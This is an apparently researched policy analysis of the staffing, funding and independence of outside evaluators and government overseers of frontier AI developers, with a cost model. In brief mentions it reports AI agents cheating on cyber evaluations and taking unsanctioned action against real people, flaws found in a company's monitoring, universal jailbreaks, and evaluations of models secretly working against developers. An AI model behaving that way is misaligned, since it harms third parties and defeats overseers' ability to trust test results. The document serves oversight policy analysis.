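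OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. Apollo will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will check the quality of the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

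| Arrangement | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; no end date reported | Similar to internal risk assessment teams | No company veto; METR can dispute redactions publicly |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic | Not reported | One chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information |
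| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; headcount not reported | Selected models, alignment tests and their results | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Outside evaluators can see much less at OpenAI than an employee can. One safety researcher told NPR that none of them can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff talk to one another (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, one of the evaluators, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

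The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organizations but noted that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which is a useful protection, but readers would still not learn what the employee said.

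Employees may be reluctant to talk in any case. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. All three, who have a dispute with OpenAI, think the new terms make it easy for the company to hide things. Other employees could reasonably worry about losing their jobs if they speak too freely.

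Anthropic compares the access it gave six METR researchers to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that the comparison works against the company, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, while six people would spend most of their time just reading internal documents. He would treat their findings as those of a pilot. John Strand, another security specialist in the same article, welcomed the access and hoped it would become standard.

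Assigning six people to each of seven developers would take 42 people, which is probably most or all of METR's staff. The present arrangement can therefore work at one or two companies, but covering the whole industry would require much more hiring.

### Who pays the evaluators and who can dismiss them

Donors fund METR's work. METR states in *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for evaluating companies but does accept free access to their models. OpenAI pays outside assessors in money or subsidized computing, regardless of their results, according to Stan Ventures' summary of OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Assessors may still hesitate to criticize a client whose next contract they want.

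Both companies choose their evaluators and can end the work without dismissing anyone. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lasts four months, so OpenAI could decline to renew it. METR's income does not depend on either company, but its evaluation would still stop if it lost access.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. An OpenAI blog post, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, describes the auditor term as an agreement to "independent assessments of our safety controls". That description leaves open who selects the auditor, what it may see and whether it can publish. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that broke its promise by dropping an auditor that criticized it would probably not be breaking the law.

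The draft Great American AI Act proposes licensing private auditors. This would let the government exclude unqualified auditors, but developers would still choose among the licensed ones. The government could instead collect a fee from each developer and assign the evaluators itself, so that a developer could not replace an evaluator for being too critical. Employing 42 evaluators at $600,000 each would cost about $25 million a year, or $3.6 million for each of seven developers.

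Government control has its own risk, as the White House showed when it removed CAISI's director after four days. Evaluators would be safer with fixed terms and a rule that officials can dismiss them only for misconduct or poor work. The companies also have a legitimate interest in that rule, because they fear evaluators could take their secrets to rivals.

### Whether an overseer should match the companies in size

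Glass.ai counted 373 safety staff at four AI companies. An overseer with as many people would cost about $170 million a year at the Institute for Progress's average cost per employee, twice the institute's figure for an equipped CAISI. The companies say the count is too low, and if they are right, matching their safety teams would cost even more.

Checking usually takes less labor than the work being checked. METR (2026) concluded in May that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey on how employees used Anthropic's models, which METR faulted for its sample size, wording and insufficiently detailed questions. METR could identify these weaknesses without repeating Anthropic's research. An overseer also doesn't have to build filters, repair training tasks or answer security alerts, as company safety teams do.

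An overseer that covers several companies also saves some work because it can use the same tests on many companies' models, such as the six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenge tasks that METR drew on for its *Frontier Risk Report*. But each developer has its own monitoring software, internal rules and ways of keeping records. An outsider has to learn all of these before noticing what is missing, while an employee can ask a colleague.

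Showing that a system is safe is the hardest part of checking it. Two researchers found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks because one working attack proves a flaw. If they had found nothing, three weeks of searching would have been weak evidence that no flaw existed. An overseer that has to vouch for a company's safety would therefore need far more people than one that only looks for problems.

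If checking takes between a tenth and a quarter of the labor of a company's safety team, an overseer of the four companies would need 37 to 93 people. It would need 75 to 187 if the companies have twice as many safety staff as Glass.ai counted. These fractions are guesses, but even the highest result is far below the number needed to match the companies' safety staff one for one.

A fixed ratio would still be a bad rule for setting the budget. Anthropic's temporary move of 150 engineers would have entitled its overseer to as many as 38 extra people for a few months. If a company halved its safety team, its overseer would lose staff too, just when the company needed more checking.

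## Why the estimates differ

Budgets for safety oversight range from CAISI's $10 million a year to the NRC's $971.5 million, mostly because they pay for different work. People also disagree about what testers should earn and how long a test takes, but those disagreements explain less of the gap.

### Seven assumptions behind the figures

Any estimate of the cost of oversight depends on assumptions about the overseer's mandate, who does the checking, how many developers and models there are, how much labor each review takes, what the staff earn, and whether the overseer needs a secure facility. It also depends on whether the aim is to estimate what the work requires or what Congress will accept.

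| Body or proposal | Yearly cost | Mandate | Who does most of the checking | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI now | $10 million | Adviser | Its own staff | Appropriation |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | Adviser | Its own staff | Ceiling on House bills |
| Equipped CAISI | $84 million | Adviser | Its own staff, with help from other agencies | Estimate of need |
| CAISI+ | $67 million to $155 million, plus set-up | Adviser with an emergency role | Its own staff | Estimate of need |
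| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million | Adviser that licenses auditors | Private auditors | Sponsor's round figure |
| UK AISI | About $80 million | Adviser | Its own staff | Actual budget |
| FAA aircraft certification | $379 million | Continuing supervisor | Manufacturers' employees | Actual budget |
| NRC | $971.5 million | Licensing and continuing supervision | Its own staff | Actual budget, mostly from fees |

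The NRC and the FAA have the strongest powers in the table, but the NRC oversees 95 reactors and the FAA oversees 1,312 aviation manufacturers, compared with about seven frontier developers. Their budgets therefore reflect the size of their industries as well as the cost of strong powers.

The $100 million in the Great American AI Act draft leaves out what developers would pay their auditors. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) favor private auditors checked by a nonprofit modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The nonprofit would need its own staff and budget.

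Lawmakers can change how many developers a law covers by moving a threshold. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, applies to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act in Congress would require a licensed auditor only above $5 billion.

No proposal for CAISI states how much labor one review would take, even though "review" can mean very different things. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly judge one system. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to achieve this. An overseer promising the second level would need more access and staff than one promising the first, even if both published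 the same number of reports.

The unit of work is also shifting from the model to the company. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine model evaluation reports from 2025 but only two from 2026, alongside two broader assessments of risks inside companies. If other overseers follow METR, their workload will depend more on the number of developers and less on the number of releases.

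Estimates of need can also go out of date. The Institute for Progress notes that the president's $27 million request is close to its own $26 million estimate for a limited CAISI. But the administration prepared the request before Anthropic released Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the models that prompted the institute to argue for more. The two figures may therefore reflect different views of the danger, despite being similar.

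### A simple cost model

Two formulas put most of these assumptions in one place:

N = S + aD + bM

Yearly cost = N × L × (1 + k) + F/T

N is the total number of staff. S is the number of standing staff, who build tests, write rules and run the organization regardless of how many models appear. D is the number of developers, and a is the number of staff assigned to each. M is the number of reviews per year, and b is the number of person-years each review takes.

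L is the loaded cost of one employee, and k is the extra share for contracts and computing. F is the cost of a secure facility, spread over its useful life of T years.

The mandate mostly determines *a*, which can be zero for an adviser but not for a continuing supervisor. Delegation lowers *a* and *b* for the government but raises someone else's costs. Politics is not a separate variable because it determines how much of the resulting cost Congress pays for.

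The inputs in the next table are illustrative. The starting case has 60 standing staff and 20 reviews a year, each taking 1.5 person-years. Each employee costs $350,000, and contracts and computing add another 20%.

| Case | Staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 90 | $37.8 million |
| Add 10 staff for each of six developers and a $215 million facility used for 10 years | 150 | $84.5 million |
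| The same, with the cost per employee doubled | 150 | $147.5 million |
| Original cost per employee, but 50 staff for each developer | 390 | $185.3 million |

The second case happens to cost almost exactly as much as the Institute for Progress's equipped CAISI, but the money would buy mostly different things. The institute's $84 million pays for 184 people who advise and test, but not for a secure facility or for anyone assigned to supervise a particular company. The second case pays for 150 people, 60 of whom only supervise.

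### What moves the total most

Figures from earlier estimates and existing bodies can replace most of the invented inputs. A middle case starts with a standing staff of 106, made up of the 70 people who would build evaluations in the equipped CAISI and its 36 support staff. It assigns six people, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, to each of seven developers. The 1.5 person-years per review come from the earlier example of 13 people working for a month, plus the NRC's allowance for leave and training.

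Each employee costs $351,000, plus 30% for extra costs, which include the Institute for Progress's separate allowance for overhead. The facility costs $215 million, the midpoint of the Federation of American Scientists' set-up range, spread over 10 years. The facility's 10-year life and the figure of 20 reviews are still guesses. The result is 178 staff and about $103 million a year.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values.

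| Input | Middle | Low | High | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff per developer | 6 | 0 (a body that only advises) | 42 (the FAA's Boeing office) | $84 million to $218 million |
| Cost per employee | $351,000 | $250,000 (CBO's average for NIST) | $710,000 (METR's middle salary, times 1.8) | $79 million to $186 million |
| Standing staff | 106 | 25 (about all of CAISI now) | 204 (the NRC's research, rule-writing and emergency staff, plus 36 support staff) | $66 million to $147 million |
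| Person-years per review | 1.5 | 0.18 (an NRC license amendment) | 7 (UK AISI's technical staff per model tested) | $91 million to $153 million |
| Facility cost per year | $21.5 million | None | $55 million ($275 million over five years) | $81 million to $136 million |
| Reviews per year | 20 | 14 (UK AISI's average) | 60 (with substantial modifications) | $99 million to $130 million |
| Share for overhead, contracts and computing | 30% | 20% (illustrative) | 57% (tests repeated eight times) | $96 million to $120 million |
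| Developers | 7 | 5 | 10 (a guess that allows for new companies) | $97 million to $111 million |

The number of staff assigned to each developer affects the total most, because it can be zero or several dozen depending on what the law requires the overseer to do. The high value comes from aviation and is probably too high for AI. With 17 staff per developer, the NRC's average per reactor, the total would be $138 million.

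Pay has the next largest effect, and it might matter more than the mandate if the FAA figure is unrealistic. Raising the cost per employee by 10% adds about $8 million, while raising the staff assigned to developers by 10% adds $2 million. The high value for pay is also somewhat inflated, because computing and office space don't become more expensive when salaries rise. Holding only overhead, contracts and computing at their middle level would reduce the $186 million to about $167 million.

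The high value for labor per review counts some people twice. UK AISI's figure of seven technical employees per model includes researchers who design tests, and the standing staff already include people who do that work.

If every input took its low value, the overseer would have about 28 people and cost $8 million a year, which is close to CAISI today. If every input took its high value, it would have more than 1,000 people and cost $1.2 billion a year, more than the NRC costs. No one has deliberately proposed either combination, but they show how reasonable-looking assumptions can multiply into annual costs more than a hundred times apart.

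The model spreads reviews evenly over the year, although several AI models can arrive in the same month, and it assumes the tenth developer is no easier to supervise than the first. It also does not account for quality, because 1.5 person-years of work costs about the same whether or not the reviewers know what to look for.

### How a yardstick changes the impression

The Institute for Progress makes $84 million look small by comparing it with a fighter jet, an hour of military spending and a medium-sized DARPA project. Other comparisons could make the same sum look extravagant. The Institute's comparisons would also make $40 million or $160 million look small, so they cannot show that $84 million is the right amount.

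Comparisons within NIST make the same sum look large. It is more than five times CAISI's current resources. To show that the sum is modest, the institute also notes that it is less than half the budget of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. But a NIST director who had to find the money could reasonably see a new center almost half that laboratory's size as a serious threat to other work.

The Federation of American Scientists compares the cost of CAISI+ with that of government supercomputing, which makes CAISI+ look like an ordinary technology project. It estimates that a standard Energy Department supercomputing facility costs $400 million to $600 million to build, and that the Oak Ridge computing center costs $200 million to $300 million a year to run. But Oak Ridge's machines serve many scientific users, and their cost depends on hardware, while the main cost of testing AI is expert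 staff.

The same list places UK AISI's initial £100 million next to CAISI's $10 million a year. The UK figure was probably not a yearly sum, so the comparison exaggerates the gap.

The largest estimate comes from scaling Britain's spending on AI oversight to the size of the US government's budget. The Institute for Progress puts the result at $850 million, about ten times its own request. That figure appears to be inflated, and even a corrected one would rise if the United States spent more on pensions, without any change in the number of AI models.

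Industry revenue is at least somewhat relevant to AI oversight. The FRONTIER Act's threshold for licensed audits is $5 billion in annual revenue. If seven developers each earned that much, $84 million would be about 0.24% of their combined revenue. If their sales tripled, the same percentage would produce $252 million. Revenue is a good guide to what the companies could pay in fees, but the overseer's work depends on the number and danger of their models, which would not necessarily triple with sales.

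Advocates could also compare the budget with the harm it might prevent. Spending $100 million a year would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss by one percentage point. This comparison is the most relevant, but nobody can measure the change in risk well enough to base a budget on it.

### Whether money matters without authority

Transformer argues that even raising CAISI's funding to UK AISI's level might not give CAISI the authority to do its job. In terms of the model, Congress could double the standing staff and the labor on each review without changing whether anyone acts on the findings.

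Money alone also wouldn't make oversight independent. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a description of CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation, according to Transformer. A month later the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, which it could have done just as easily to a larger center.

Supporters of more funding can reply that expertise gives a body influence even when the law does not. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* credits UK AISI's findings with strengthening safeguards and informing companies' deployment decisions. While testing biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, UK AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new "universal jailbreaks", methods that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. Developers have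 good reasons of their own to fix such flaws.

However, the factsheet is a government's description of its own work. Fixing a flaw also usually costs a developer much less than postponing a release.

Authority can also fail without expertise. When the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's models in 2026, CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision. The EU AI Office has stronger powers designed for overseeing AI, but it is still trying to hire the people who would use them.

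Supporters of funding can also point to timing. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that legislation on the subject may advance in bursts, with little happening until a frightening incident creates sudden interest in strengthening CAISI. Congress can pass new powers within weeks of an incident, but assembling a good testing team takes years. Money spent now would therefore partly pay for readiness, even if developers ignored most of the center's advice in the meantime.

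That argument is strongest if Congress protects the team as well as funding it. H.R. 9363 would write CAISI's role into law, which would make it harder for a hostile administration to get rid of, according to Transformer. Some lawmakers have considered moving the center to the Energy, State or War Department, because the Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth, which could conflict with safety. Moving the center would end that conflict but would not by itself prevent political interference, since the president also appoints the heads of those departments.

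New York chose to give its oversight office authority from the start. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, which creates an office with rulemaking power inside the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The department will also charge fees, handle enforcement and publish a yearly report on AI safety, according to another law firm, Alston & Bird. The act takes effect in January 2027 and will test whether an office with powers and its own income can attract the experts that CAISI lacks.

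The estimates differ because they make different assumptions about what a developer would do with an unwelcome finding about a valuable model. A well-funded adviser could achieve most of what a regulator could if the developer would delay the release voluntarily. If the developer would release the model anyway, a larger advisory budget would mainly produce better-informed warnings. The record so far supports paying for expertise first when a flaw is cheap to fix and for authority first when it is not, so a credible overseer eventually needs both.

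### Whether AI tools will reduce evaluators' work

AI might also change the number of people an overseer needs. Evaluators spend much of their time reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did during a test. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 of them, many the equivalent of dozens of pages long. If half had 24 pages and each page took a minute to read, that half would take about 1,280 hours. That is almost a person-year, or more than half the labor the middle case allows for one review.

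Software can do part of this reading. CAISI has said manual review could be "prohibitively time-consuming" and uses AI models to search transcripts for cheating, such as looking up an answer online. It began with AI reviewers that flagged too much, had people check the results, and refined the instructions. The tool became more reliable when it was also given each task's intended solution. CAISI expects people to keep inspecting transcripts, with AI helping them choose which ones to read.

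People will probably still have plenty to read, because models now misbehave in tests often enough to need investigation. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. It also disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. In October it described security changes to its tests and the work still to do. A tool can flag such behavior within minutes, but somebody then has to find the cause, warn the victims and repair the test environment.

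Other tools save computing power. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduced optstop, software that ends an evaluation once further runs would barely change the result. It tracks the uncertainty around a model's score and keeps testing where it is high. In trials, it avoided 57% to 97% of planned runs without affecting the estimated scores.

Those savings were measured on public benchmarks of mathematics, science questions and writing, in which each run is short. They also depend on how many runs the evaluator planned, so a test with fewer planned runs leaves less room for savings. Optstop requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because a safety test may be meant to detect a single rare success. Savings may therefore be smallest in tests for the most dangerous abilities.

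Agent tests have generally been harder to shorten than simple question-and-answer tests. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, reports that researchers have cut the computing needed for the simple tests by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. The best reduction for agent tests is a factor of only 2 to 3.5, achieved by keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts solved.

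That method suits leaderboards better than oversight. It keeps tasks of medium difficulty, which work well for ranking models, but discards the tasks that would show an overseer whether a model can do something earlier models could not.

The hardest tasks also tend to cost the most. *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models translate advanced mathematics into a form that a computer can check, cost $125,606 to run on nine models in late 2026. Tasks that one model or none could solve accounted for 52% of that cost, and unsuccessful attempts accounted for 62%. Each attempt cost about $41 on average, compared with about $1.84 on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a broader set of agent tests described in the Hugging Face article. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the gap shows that an older average might be a poor predictor of what a harder test will cost.

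Testing costs rise fairly regularly with task length. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how many tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, an agent needs to complete a task. A task that takes a person a minute needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. A test with too low a token limit can badly underestimate what a model can do. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the length of cyber task that the best models could reliably complete from about two hours to 14.

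Falling prices offset some of this. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that models were getting cheaper to run, but the overall cost of benchmarking them was rising. The average cost of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, stayed roughly constant, though some models cost thousands of dollars to test. The analysis excluded newer agent benchmarks, which it described as becoming prohibitively expensive.

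Running *AutoformBench* cost about $14,000 per model. An overseer would spend roughly $2.8 million to run ten tests of that size on 20 models, which is within the $5.7 million that the Institute for Progress set aside for computing. But models behave differently from one attempt to the next, and the Hugging Face article suggests eight repetitions for a statistically credible result. That would raise the computing cost to about $22 million and the total in the middle case from $103 million to $120 million. Shortening the tests by a factor of 2 to 3.5 would reduce the computing cost to between $6 million and $11 million.

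Developers could cut much of the cost by giving overseers free access, as several already do for METR. Overseers could also save money by sharing results. According to the Hugging Face article, companies, academics and auditors repeatedly pay to run the same tests. CAISI and UK AISI have already jointly evaluated one model, Kimi K3. Sharing between governments probably threatens their independence less than relying on free access from developers.

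The savings in labor look smaller. If AI tools halved the work in each review, the middle case would need 15 fewer people and cost about $7 million less. Halving the 70-person staff that builds evaluations would save $16 million, but people would still have to design the tests, because optstop and the transcript tools only help run them and read the results.

Designing test tasks is likely to become harder. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most tasks behind METR's original measure of AI progress took people eight hours or less, so METR has to build longer ones as models improve. When too few tasks are hard enough, the results become imprecise. Understanding AI, a newsletter, pointed out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. Timing three people on each of 100 tasks takes 2,400 hours of work if each task lasts eight hours, and 12,000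 hours, or about eight person-years, if each lasts 40 hours, before anyone tests a model.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that the cost of replacing outdated tests may rise faster and faster as models improve, because fewer people can write questions that challenge the better models, and those people take years to train. This argument is theoretical, not based on measurement. AI models might become good at writing hard tests, but an overseer would then have to make sure that a model had not written tests that it or its successors could easily pass.

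More frequent releases would add to the work even if tests became no harder. If developers' modifications raised the number of reviews from 20 to 60 a year, AI tools would have to cut the labor in each review by two-thirds to keep the number of reviewers at 30.
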